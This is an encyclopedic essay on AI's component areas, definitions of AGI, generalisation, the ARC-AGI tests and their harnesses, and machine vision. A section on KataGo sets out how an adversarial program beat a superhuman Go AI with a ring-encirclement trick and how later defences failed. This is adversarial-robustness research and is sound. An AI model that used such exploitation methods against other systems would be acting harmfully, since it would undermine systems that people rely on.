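# The component areas of artificial intelligence and their role in artificial general intelligence

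## The areas of AI and the meaning of general intelligence

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the branch of computer science that deals with machines that can do things for which people need intelligence, such as recognising a face, proving a theorem or crossing a crowded room. Researchers have traditionally divided it by task. Perception turns images, sound and other sensor data into a description of the surroundings. Reasoning and decision-making covers drawing conclusions and choosing what to do. Motion and manipulation covers moving a body and handling objects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means an AI system that matches people across the whole range of cognitive tasks, rather than in a single area. Definitions of AGI differ, which affects which area matters most. If a machine with no physical skill can qualify as AGI, motion and manipulation may help in developing it but is not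 a requirement.

### How AI came to have areas

*A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955), a funding request, gave the field its name. It proposed a two-month study by ten people the following summer, based on the conjecture that every feature of intelligence can be described precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. It listed seven problems: writing programs that make full use of a computer's capacity, getting a computer to use language, arranging artificial neurons so that they form concepts, measuring how much calculation a problem takes, self-improvement, forming abstractions, and the role of randomness in creativity. The list has no entry for vision or movement, and it mentions sensory data only once, as raw material for abstractions.

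The later division by task is easier to see in the standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who derive it from the Turing test. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed this test in 1950. A person exchanges written messages with an unseen partner, and a machine passes if the person cannot tell that it is a machine. Russell and Norvig reason that a computer needs natural language processing to hold the conversation, knowledge representation to store what it knows, automated reasoning to answer questions and draw conclusions, and machine learning to adapt to new circumstances and detect patterns. It does not need eyes or hands, because Turing thought it unnecessary to imitate a person physically.

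The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad thought this was not enough. *Other Bodies, Other Minds* (Harnad, 1991) points out that people do much more than correspond, since they also recognise, handle and describe real objects. Harnad's "Total Turing Test" therefore requires a robot that can do everything people do in the real world, in a way that people cannot distinguish from how a human does it. The robot needs computer vision and speech recognition to perceive, and robotics to move about and manipulate things. With these additions, Russell and Norvig count six disciplines, which in their view make up most of AI.

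Vision and speech recognition belong to perception; knowledge representation and automated reasoning belong to reasoning and decision-making; and robotics belongs to motion and manipulation. Language and machine learning fit into no single area, since a system may need them for any task. The derivation presents the field neatly but is a poor guide to its history, since Russell and Norvig remark that AI researchers have put little effort into passing the Turing test. A list of disciplines also doesn't prove that the abilities behind them are separable. Harnad doubted that the human capacity for chess is a module independent of the capacities to see, move and reason. Six years later, IBM's program Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, without being able to see or move a piece. This shows that engineers can build some skills in isolation, though it leaves open whether those skills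 are separable in humans.

### Why the areas drifted apart

Some early projects, such as the robot Shakey, spanned several disciplines, but such breadth became rarer in the 1970s and 1980s. Sloman (2006), in *How to Put the Pieces of AI Together Again*, gives a largely sociological explanation. As the field grew, researchers found that every problem contained further deep problems, and keeping up with one specialty took all their time. Specialists formed their own communities, with their own conferences and journals. Most newcomers had graduated in other disciplines, had to learn the subject fast, and often read only what their supervisors read. When bold predictions failed, researchers blamed the tools and formed rival camps around new ones, which divided the field further.

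Funding also steered AI research toward specific applications. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) describes two "AI winters", from the mid-1970s to 1980 and from the late 1980s to the mid-1990s, when funding and investment shrank after inflated hopes. During the second, research funding tended to go to applications such as image understanding, natural language or planning rather than to general approaches. The difficulty of building general systems also played a part. According to Wang (2007), in *Artificial General Intelligence*, mainstream AI turned to solving problems one domain at a time after the ambitious general projects had failed.

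The expert systems of the 1980s came out of this turn. Each combined a program for drawing inferences with a store of if-then rules, which engineers had extracted from specialists in one subject. R1, for example, configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Such systems could not learn, lacked common sense, and gave unreliable answers near the edge of their subject. Each new subject required a new set of rules, and writing the rules was the main expense.

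Brachman (2006), in *(AA)AI More than the Sum of Its Parts*, feared that specialisation would defeat the field's original purpose. On this view, intelligence comes from many components working together, none of them intelligent alone, and a field divided into specialties has no place for studying how those components interact. Brachman, Sloman and Wang all wanted to reunite the areas of AI, so they may have slightly overstated how unified the field once was. The seven problems on the Dartmouth list were only loosely related and hardly formed a unified programme. Accounts of when the field split also differ somewhat, with Brachman starting from the common view that AI was still one field around 1980 and Sloman dating the breakup from the 1970s.

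### Neural networks as a common method

A shared technique, the neural network, brought the areas closer again. A neural network is a program made of many simple units, loosely modelled on nerve cells and arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights determine what the network does, and they come from training rather than being written by a programmer. During training, a computer runs the network on an example, measures how far the output is from the desired one, calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, and adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it. It then repeats this with more examples, often many millions of them.

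Training a neural network requires only examples and a measure of error, whereas building an expert system requires someone to state the rules. This is why neural networks can be used in areas of AI that have little else in common. For example, people can label photographs of cats and dogs even though they can't write down exactly how to tell them apart.

Neural networks are as old as the field of AI, but they were out of favour for a long time. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert showed that the perceptron, an early network, could not compute even the simple function "one or the other, but not both". Senator recounts that researchers then largely abandoned the approach. Senator traces today's systems to a breakthrough in computer vision in 2012 and the invention of the transformer in 2017. Specialised graphics chips and the huge amount of data on the internet made it possible to train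 much larger networks.

A transformer is a neural network that processes sequences of tokens, which are small pieces of data converted into lists of numbers. A token can be a word or part of a word in text, a small square patch of an image, or perhaps one step of a robot's movement. At each layer, the transformer calculates how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes in information from them in proportion. In the sentence "the cup fell off the shelf because it was crooked", the numbers for "it" can draw heavily on "shelf" and lightly on "cup". A language model is a network, today usually a transformer, that learns to predict the next token of a text and generates text by doing this repeatedly. The transformer's calculation doesn't require tokens to be words, so researchers in vision, speech and robotics could adopt the same design.

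Developers can also reuse the trained network itself. They train a foundation model, which is a large neural network, on broad data and then apply it to many tasks, sometimes with a little extra training for each. Deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers, has also changed textbooks. Pearson's description of the fourth edition of Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* lists revised coverage of vision, language and speech that reflects this influence. Senator counted the papers at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence that had "large language model" or its abbreviation in the title, and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025.

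Paper titles partly reflect what is fashionable, and using the same method in several areas does not produce one system that works in all of them. If one transformer is trained on photographs and another on proofs, the first will not be able to write proofs.

### What researchers have meant by AGI

The term AGI has two separate origins. Mark Gubrud used it in 1997 in *Nanotechnology and International Security*, a draft paper about future arms races. Gubrud meant systems that rival the human brain in complexity and speed, reason with general knowledge, and can replace human intelligence in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations". The examples include organising a mine or a factory, piloting an airplane and planning a battle. Gubrud defined these systems by their usefulness at work and in war, and added that they need no competence irrelevant to their application. *Measuring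 Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) omits the words "industrial or military" when quoting this definition, which makes the original sound broader than it was.

The term's second origin was in a search for a book title. Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a collection on AI with broad, human-level abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", and they asked friends for something less controversial. Shane Legg, who had once worked for Goertzel, suggested "Artificial General Intelligence" without knowing of Gubrud's paper. Burnell and colleagues, including Legg, date this to 2001, while Goertzel, in *Who coined the term "AGI"?*, remembers "2002 or so". Goertzel liked that the name recalled the "g factor", the general ability that IQ tests are supposed to measure, though he conceded that no real system will ever be totally general.

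Goertzel's circle contrasted AGI with narrow systems, which engineers build or train for one task or one family of tasks. Adams, Arel and colleagues (2012), in *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence*, give Deep Blue as the classic example, since it could only play chess unless people substantially reprogrammed it. IBM's Watson, which beat two champions of the quiz show Jeopardy! in 2011, would also have needed reprogramming before it could work in insurance or a call centre. Adams and colleagues adopted as a goal for AGI a standard that the AI pioneer Nils Nilsson had proposed in 2005, that human-level AI would make it possible to automate most of the tasks people do for pay. Many of those tasks are physical, so Nilsson's standard implicitly includes physical abilities.

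Definitions from 2025 and 2026 focus less on jobs and more on mental ability, and they disagree about whether to include physical skill. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as an AI that can handle at least as wide a range of mental tasks as a well-educated adult, at least as well. They take ten components from a psychological theory of human abilities, give each a tenth of the total score, and treat 100% as AGI. They deliberately leave out motor skill and the sense of touch because they want to measure the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The separation is not complete, since the speed component includes moving a pointer such as a virtual mouse, and the hearing component includes how natural a synthetic voice sounds.

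Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind also use ten mental faculties, but one of theirs is "generation", the ability to produce outputs such as speech, text, motor movements and computer commands. Generation includes motor control, meaning control of a body or of robotic actuators. They mention that touch is useful, for instance in cooking or manufacturing, but do not include it in their taxonomy. The two definitions therefore differ much more on movement than on touch.

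An earlier Google DeepMind framework, proposed by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues in 2023, took a middle position. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), it held that physical abilities make a system more general but are not required for generality. *Physical AI* (2026) describes a separate goal, "physical AGI", which it defines as a system that combines broad understanding, learning and reasoning with reliable action in the physical world, and that can solve unfamiliar problems there about as well as capable people. The word "physical" would be redundant if everyone took AGI to include a body.

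### Two test cases

A system that only proves theorems is narrow on any of these definitions. Hendrycks and colleagues would give it at most the ten points for mathematics and some of the ten for reasoning. A harder case is a system that proves theorems, converses, sees, hears, remembers and plans as well as an educated adult, but cannot pick up a cup. On their definition it can score 100%. This agrees with how we judge people, since nobody thinks a paralysed person is less intelligent for being unable to pick up a cup. The same system fails Harnad's test and is not a physical AGI. By Nilsson's standard, the result depends on how much paid work needs hands.

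For Burnell and colleagues, whether a system without motor control can match the generality of human intelligence depends on how the tests are scored. They write that a system cannot match it if it lags behind people in any one of the ten faculties. But motor control is only one of the abilities under generation, and they leave open how to combine the tests within a faculty. With a simple average, excellent speech and text could hide a complete lack of motor control. If every ability had to reach the human level, the system would fail. Their definition is therefore less strict about physical skill than the list of faculties suggests.

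A robot that cooks, cleans and does the laundry in any home but cannot do algebra falls short of AGI under the definition by Hendrycks and colleagues. Algebra is one of the definition's five topics in mathematics, and only a full score counts as AGI. The robot earns points for sight, planning and memory for places, but none for its manual skill at cooking and laundry. The definition's standard is a well-educated adult, which seems harsh given how many competent adults have forgotten their algebra. Burnell and colleagues would compare the robot with a representative sample of adults who have at least finished secondary school. Many of them would also do badly at algebra, so the gap might matter little in that comparison.

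Both definitions test what a system can do now. In 2007, Wang and Goertzel proposed instead that an AGI must have the potential to solve any problem in any domain, "given proper experience", even if it cannot yet solve every kind of problem. Under this definition, the robot's ignorance of algebra does not show that it lacks general intelligence unless somebody has tried to teach it. Two housekeeping robots could have the same algebra score before lessons, yet one might work through a school textbook in a week while the other never got past the first chapter.

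## What it means for an AI system to generalise

An AI system generalises when it succeeds on cases that differ from those in its training. The more the cases differ, the stronger the evidence that it can generalise. For example, a housekeeping robot that works through an algebra textbook generalises further than one that gets stuck in the first chapter.

Take a machine that sorts fruit in a packing house. A camera looks down on a conveyor belt, a neural network labels each fruit as an apple or a pear, and an arm moves the fruit to the right crate. The developers trained the network on 100,000 labelled photographs from that belt. The machine could then meet five kinds of novelty, roughly in order of difficulty:

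1. New cases. The machine meets apples and pears it has never seen, but of the same varieties, on the same belt and under the same lamps.
2. Changed conditions. Someone replaces the lamps, dust settles on the lens, or an unfamiliar variety of apple arrives.
3. New combinations. The machine has learned to tell apples from pears and, in separate training, to set aside bruised apples. The manager now wants it to set aside bruised pears. Researchers call success at this compositional generalisation.
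4. New tasks. The manager shows the machine two finished gift boxes and asks for more in the same pattern.
5. New areas. The manager asks it to plan the week's deliveries, a problem of reasoning and decision-making that needs neither the camera nor the arm.

There is a simple statistical guarantee only for new cases. Suppose the developers hold back 1,000 photographs, chosen at random, and the network labels 98% of them correctly. Its accuracy on future fruit from that belt is then very probably between 97% and 99%. But this assumes that the future fruit resembles the test fruit. Under different lamps, the network's accuracy might stay at 98% or fall to 60%, and the developers cannot tell which from this test.

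The order is only approximate, since a system that can handle new tasks may still do badly when conditions change. What counts as new also depends on the training. If the developers had included thousands of gift boxes in the training data, packing another one would only be a new case. Foundation models are hard to place on the ladder because their training data is so broad, and so little of it is public, that outsiders often can't tell whether a model was trained on a particular task.

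### Skill and the efficiency of learning

François Chollet, then an AI researcher at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) that tests of AI measured skill at a task when they should measure how efficiently a system acquires skill. Developers can increase a system's skill at a task by writing their own knowledge into the program or by supplying almost unlimited training data. If one fruit sorter needs 100,000 photographs to reach 98% accuracy and another needs ten, they are equally skilled, but the second is much better at learning.

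In simplified form, Chollet's measure is

intelligence = average over tasks of [generalisation difficulty ÷ (priors + experience)]

Generalisation difficulty is the share of the solution that the training examples do not reveal. Priors are the relevant knowledge the system starts with, and experience is the relevant information it gets while learning. The ten-photograph sorter would therefore lose much of its lead if its developers had given it a detailed description of apples and pears beforehand. Chollet defines these quantities using the lengths of the shortest computer programs that perform certain tasks. No procedure can calculate these lengths in general, so the formula is more useful as a definition than as a practical measure.

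Learning efficiency matters when the work changes or examples are scarce, which happens in many jobs, but not all. The packing house's owner wants sorted fruit and may be happy with a machine that needed 100,000 photographs to learn the task. Under a definition of AGI based on paid work, such as Nilsson's, a system already trained in every skill would qualify even if it learned slowly.

### What the no-free-lunch theorem implies

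According to the no-free-lunch theorem, all learning methods do equally well on unseen cases if we average over every possible problem with equal weight. David Wolpert proved this for learning from examples in 1996 and extended it to search problems with William Macready in 1997. Some people have concluded from the theorem that general intelligence is impossible.

A small example shows why. Fruits described by three yes-or-no features (red, round and soft) come in eight kinds. An unknown rule determines which kinds to keep, and the learner sees the right answer for six of them. Four rules fit those six answers, one for each way of labelling the remaining two kinds. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it gets both right under one rule, one right under two rules, and neither right under the fourth. Averaged over the four rules, it gets one out of two right, the same as tossing a coin.

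A learner has to assume something about the world in order to generalise. According to the no free lunch theorem, if it beats guessing on some problems, it must do worse than guessing on others. But the theorem weights all possible problems equally, and in the overwhelming majority of them, similar inputs are no more likely to share an output than dissimilar ones. The problems people face have regularities. Similar fruits, for example, tend to have similar properties. A method that exploits such regularities can do well on a huge range of real problems, while doing worse than guessing on problems that never come up. Chollet concluded that generality is always relative to some range of tasks. AGI, as most people define it, only needs to cover the range of tasks that humans can do.

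### A general method is not a general system

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows how a method can be much more general than anything it produces. *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go through self-play* (Silver et al., 2018) describes the system. AlphaZero starts with the rules of a game and a neural network with random weights. For any position, the network estimates which moves are promising and who will win. A search program uses these estimates to look ahead and choose moves as the system plays whole games against itself. Training then adjusts the network so that its estimates come closer to the moves the search preferred and to the actual results. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from.

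The same algorithm, with almost the same settings, beat the strongest existing programs in all three games. But the researchers trained a separate network from scratch for each game. The chess network could not play shogi or even accept a shogi position as input, because shogi has a larger board and different pieces. It handled an enormous number of chess positions that it had never seen, which is success at new cases on the ladder. The method worked on new tasks, though people had to supply the rules and decide how to represent each board.

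AlphaZero also learned slowly by Chollet's standard, playing about 44 million training games of chess. Someone who played twenty games a day for sixty years would play about 440,000, a hundredth as many.

### How a weak player beat a superhuman one

Even a system that succeeds at new cases can be less reliable than it looks. KataGo is an open-source Go program that trains in much the same way as AlphaZero and plays far better than any human. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. They froze KataGo's network so that it could not learn from its defeats. When the attacking program looked ahead, it used KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies, instead of assuming that KataGo would play well. It trained against weaker versions of KataGo before stronger ones.

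The attacker won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at a superhuman setting of 4,096 search steps per move. Even with ten million steps per move, KataGo lost 72% of the time. Yet the attacker played Go badly enough that human amateurs could beat it. It won by getting KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then slowly surrounding the ring. KataGo apparently failed to detect the danger to the ring until it was too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur player and one of the researchers, learned the method and won 14 out of 15 games without computer help during play.

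Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024). The first was a version of KataGo that its developers had trained on hand-made examples of the ring positions. For the second, the researchers alternated between training new attackers and training KataGo to resist them. For the third, they replaced KataGo's network with a vision transformer, which was designed for images. Some of these defences stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers won 91% of games against the first, 81% against the second and 78% against the third, mostly with new variations on the ring.

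The comparison with people is a little unfair, since nobody can search for a grandmaster's weaknesses by playing millions of games against a frozen copy of them. But a grandmaster who lost to the same trick three times would start to look out for it, while KataGo, despite its superhuman skill, had no way to learn from a handful of defeats.

### The ARC-AGI tests

Chollet designed a test, now called ARC-AGI-1, to go with the 2019 definition. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which a rule, such as filling every enclosed space with yellow, turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles require only ideas that Chollet considers basic to human thought, such as objects, symmetry, and inside and outside. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorised answers don't help.

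The ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit that Chollet co-founded, describes in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) how AI systems beat the first two versions of the benchmark. In 2020 the winning program in a public contest solved about 20% of the hidden puzzles by trying out combinations of hand-written operations. Language models that answered straight away did badly regardless of their size. Scores rose sharply from 2024, when contestants began to retrain networks briefly on each puzzle's examples and OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. ARC-AGI-2, a harder version, came out in March 2025, and the winner of that year's contest scored 24%. By November 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

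Some of this progress may reflect familiarity with the format. While solving an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, Google's Gemini 3 correctly matched numbers to colours in its reasoning, although the foundation's instructions did not mention the colour code or name the test. A developer can also have a model generate and solve millions of similar puzzles, which makes the hidden puzzles closer to new cases of a familiar task than to new tasks.

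ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple turn-based games on a grid of 64 by 64 cells. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. The player has to find out by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine what the earlier ones taught. For each level, the score is

(human baseline number of actions ÷ player's number of actions)²

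with a cap on the credit for beating the baseline. A system that finishes every level but needs twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25%, and one that needs ten times as many scores 1%. A low score therefore need not mean that a system solved almost nothing. Harvey (2026), in *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test*, reports one critic's complaint that the method was designed to make scores low. The claim that humans can solve 100% of the games also needs some care. It means that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it, and the baseline comes only from people who completed the level. An average member of the public would score less than 100%.

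At launch, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% in July (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September, and GPT-6.2 Astra had reached 70.3% by November. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored higher, at 79% according to the writer Zvi Mowshowitz in November and 81.2% according to *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). All these scores come from the foundation's standard setup. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with an adapted setup.

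These results are strong evidence that models can now learn new tasks from very little experience of them. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that, with the adapted setup, GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median successful human on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient than machines even after machines could finish the games.

However, the score counts only moves in the game, not the model's calculations between moves or anything it learned in training. Chollet's formula would include both where relevant. In the run that scored 99.9%, Astra's calculations cost about $340 per game, while having a person attempt a game cost about $13.

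The games are also all small and predictable, and each has a definite way to win, so success shows generalisation to new tasks within a narrow format but is little evidence of generalisation to new areas. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that OpenAI nevertheless declared, based on the 99.9% result, that AGI had arrived. ARC Prize disagreed, as did the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of claims about AI. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) calls the model impressive but expects many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and considers the robustness of its abilities the key unknown.

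### Does the harness count?

The difference between the standard and adapted scores comes from the harness, the software around a model that shows it the game, stores its notes and carries out its moves. The foundation's standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The adapted harness uses memory features that the model's developer built. For OpenAI's models, it preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses older material when the record grows too long.

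| Model | Standard harness | With the developer's memory features | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (July 2026) | 7.8% | 38.3% | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October 2026) | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |

OpenAI started the dispute in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol's poor result. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that in one game, no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first level, but GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels once it could keep its reasoning.

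The foundation had good reasons to be wary of harnesses. Before the launch, it hired researchers to build some while looking at only three of the games, then tested them on others. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without it. The harness contained a strategy that helped where it happened to fit, but that strategy reflected the researchers' intelligence rather than the model's.

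Burnell and colleagues instead recommend testing the whole system, including any built-in tools, because developers often do not disclose how their systems work, the parts may be impossible to separate, and a test of the model alone would not show how the product behaves in use. They acknowledge the awkward consequence that a model seems to become more intelligent when it gets a better harness, as if a person became more intelligent by picking up a calculator.

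But a harness that discards a model's reasoning gives it a handicap that no human player had, since the people who tested the games could remember why they had made their last move. Remembering one's own thoughts is not much like using a calculator. The foundation replies that a future AGI should be able to manage with its own notes. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a more useful distinction from Chollet. He rules out harnesses that are built for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that every customer can use if testers report them and their cost.

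That seems right, because generalisation depends on whether the system or its developers supplied the knowledge of the task. A general memory contains no knowledge of the games, so any improvement it brings is the system's own achievement. By this criterion the adapted scores are legitimate, and the standard scores measure something narrower, which is how well a model performs when it has to write down everything it needs to remember.

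Some cases fall in between. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56% on the public leaderboard of the ARC-AGI-3 contest, using a compressed open model on a single graphics card. Its agents test hypotheses with short bursts of moves, and keep files of confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable programs. Any good experimenter works in a similar way, and the model was not trained on the test games. But Frieder designed the system for this contest, so the score partly measures how well Frieder understood this type of problem. Testing the system on tasks other than grid games would help to show how much of its ability is general.

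A model can also build part of the harness itself. In another setup, ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra write and run its own code. In a maze game with guards, it wrote a program to find routes, then added rules for combat and a model of how the patrols moved. Nobody had given it those programs, so they count as something it learned. But they make the comparison with people less direct, since the human players had no computer to program or a notepad to write on.

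## Machine vision and perception

To see what perception involves, imagine a photograph of a kitchen in which a cat is sitting on a table, between a glass of milk and an open carton with seven eggs in it. Getting from the light in that room to a useful conclusion takes five kinds of work:

1. Sensing. The camera measures the light and stores it as millions of pixels, each with three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue.
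2. Recognition. The system names what the picture contains: a cat, a glass, some eggs.
3. Locating objects. It marks where each thing is, with a box or an exact outline.
4. Scene understanding. It works out how the things relate to each other. The cat is on the table, and the glass is close to the edge.
5. Visual reasoning. It draws a conclusion that the picture does not show. The carton has room for twelve eggs, so five are missing.

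A system can recognize objects well but locate them poorly. In *GPT-5.6 Sol 视觉能力暴涨三倍*, the journalist 钟 (2026) describes tests by the computer-vision company Roboflow in which OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could tell that something was in a picture but was close to guessing where. It scored 13.8 for locating objects, and its successor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 46.2.

### From pixels to an answer

Most current vision models are transformers. Developers of the leading models publish few details, but the openly documented ones work roughly as follows.

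1. The program shrinks the photograph, for example to 224 by 224 pixels, and cuts it into 196 square patches of 16 by 16 pixels. One patch might contain the cat's left ear.
2. Each patch consists of 768 numbers, since it has 256 pixels with three colour values each. The network multiplies these by learned weights to get a vector, a list of numbers that represents the patch. It adds another vector for the patch's position, because otherwise it could not distinguish the photograph from a shuffled version of it.
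3. Attention mixes information between patches. The vector for the ear draws on the patches with the whiskers and the other ear. After a dozen or more layers, it represents part of a cat on a table, where it began as a brown triangle.
4. Another small network converts the patch vectors into the format that a language model uses for its tokens.

The result is a vision-language model, a foundation model that takes both images and text as input. *BTS* (2026) describes the last stage for one such model, LLaVA-1.5. The program puts the image tokens before the user's question, and the language model uses both to generate an answer.

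This design has two weaknesses. First, attention compares every patch with every other, so doubling the photograph's width and height produces four times as many patches and sixteen times as many comparisons. Shrinking the image reduces this work but may blur the eggs together. Second, the language model can answer without using the image. *BTS* removes the image tokens to measure what the model would answer from the words alone. Asked how many eggs are in a carton, the model without the image might well answer twelve, because cartons usually hold twelve, and the same association can override what is in the picture.

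Before transformers, most vision systems were convolutional networks. These slide small grids of weights across the image, so a grid that responds to vertical edges detects them anywhere in the picture. Later layers combine edges into shapes and shapes into objects. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered such a network in a contest based on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. For each picture, the network output five of 1,000 possible categories. The correct category was missing from the five 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up, and most vision researchers soon switched to neural networks.

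### Matching pictures with captions

People had to label every photograph in ImageNet. OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, learned from 400 million pictures that already had captions on the internet. Its image network turns each picture into one vector, and its text network does the same for each caption. Training pulls the vectors of matching pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart, so researchers call the method contrastive.

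For each photograph in a batch, the loss, or measure of error, is

loss = −ln [ exp(s₁/τ) ÷ (exp(s₁/τ) + exp(s₂/τ) + … ) ]

s₁ is the photograph's similarity to its own caption, and s₂ and so on are its similarities to the other captions in the batch. Similarity is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The temperature, τ, is a small number that magnifies the differences between similarities. The fraction in brackets is the probability the model assigns to the right caption, and the loss is small when this probability is close to 1.

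Suppose that a batch has only two pairs, that each vector has only two numbers, and that τ is 0.1. The similarities are:

| | "A cat on a kitchen table" (0.8, 0.6) | "A truck on a motorway" (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|
| Kitchen photograph (1, 0) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Truck photograph (0, 1) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

For the kitchen photograph, dividing the similarities by τ gives 8 and 6. Since exp(8) is about 2,981 and exp(6) about 403, the probability of the right caption is 2,981 ÷ 3,384, or 88%, and the loss is 0.127. If training turns the vectors until the similarities are 0.96 and 0.28, the loss falls to 0.001. If the captions had been swapped, the initial loss would have been 2.127. CLIP also calculates the loss from each caption to the photographs and averages the two losses, which are equal in this symmetrical example.

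The loss only rewards the model for noticing details that help it pick out the right caption. In this batch, noticing the cat is enough. The number of eggs would matter only if another caption described a similar kitchen with a different number, and captions rarely give exact counts or positions. This is probably one reason vision-language models have trouble counting, though developers train them further on more precise questions. *An Introduction to Vision-Language Modeling* (2024) points to a deeper difficulty in that language comes in separate units, while visual concepts often have no clear boundaries.

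### Outlines, distance, video, speech and touch

Segmentation means finding the pixels that belong to an object. With Meta's Segment Anything, released in 2023, a user can click on a glass in an image and get its outline. The usual score is the area shared by the predicted and true outlines divided by the total area they cover. If the prediction covers 900 of the glass's 1,000 pixels and 100 pixels of the table, the score is 900 ÷ 1,100, or 0.82.

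Depth is harder to get from one photograph, because a small glass nearby and a large one further away can produce the same image. Two cameras side by side solve this, since near objects shift more between the views than distant ones. With a single camera, a network has to rely on regularities such as the usual size of a glass, so it could misjudge distances in a picture of a doll's house.

Video shows change over time, but one minute at 24 frames per second contains 1,440 frames, so a model often processes only a sample and may miss a brief event, such as a cat's paw touching a glass. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions about images and short videos. GPT-6 Astra's score on the videos rose by 17.9 percentage points when it could use up to 500 frames per video instead of 10.

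Speech recognition uses much the same methods. A program converts sound into a picture of how strong each pitch is at each moment, and a transformer turns this picture into text. Conversation is harder. On the leaderboard of Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI, the best system that answers in text scores 60.4 in spoken dialogues of several turns, and the best that answers aloud scores 48.5. A system can lose points in such a test without mishearing anything, for example by forgetting what the user said earlier.

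Touch has the least data of the senses that robots commonly use. People have uploaded billions of photographs and videos, but there is no comparable archive of what objects feel like. A robot has to press or grip something to record a touch, so the data grows only as fast as robots can handle things. Some touch sensors also measure pressure at a few points, while others film a soft pad from behind as it deforms. A network trained on one kind may not work with the other.

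### What models could see in 2026

*Vision language models are blind* (2024) became well known for showing that leading models often failed at tasks such as deciding whether two circles overlap. The title no longer fits, but some of the weaknesses lasted into 2026. *BabyVision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduced 388 questions modelled on visual tasks for young children. Adults scored 94.1%, and the best model, Gemini 3 Pro, scored 49.7%. In a pilot study, Gemini was about 20% behind six-year-olds. The Decoder's *Even the best AI models fail at visual tasks toddlers handle easily* reports that no model scored above 20.5% at counting three-dimensional blocks, while people scored 100%. On one task that involved following lines through crossings, Gemini scored 83.3% and most other models scored zero.

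Three newer comparisons of models with people give very different results. In Andon Labs' *Blueprint-Bench 2*, models draw the floor plans of 50 apartments from about 20 photographs of each. Guo and colleagues ask about things that people infer at a glance, such as whether a car would fit between two others or why someone has stopped running after a bus. *HumanSightBench* (Su, Lin and colleagues, 2026) contains 2,876 questions about what is plainly visible.

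| Test | Best model | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor plans (0 = chance, 1 = perfect) | 0.586 (Gemini 4 Carbon) | 0.586 | Andon Labs |
| Inferences at a glance | 55.4% (Gemini 4 Argon) | 93.1% | Scale Labs, Guo and colleagues |
| Visible details | 65.6% (GPT-6 Astra) | Three people solved every question | Su and colleagues |
| Visible details, counting only | 27.5% (GPT-6 Astra) | Three people solved every question | Su and colleagues |

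The tie on floor plans is impressive, but people also scored well short of perfect. In the glance test, GPT-6 Astra's score fell from 53.6% to 6.6% when the researchers removed the pictures, so questions that models could answer without looking do not explain the large gap. Questions about people's intentions and social roles were the hardest for most models.

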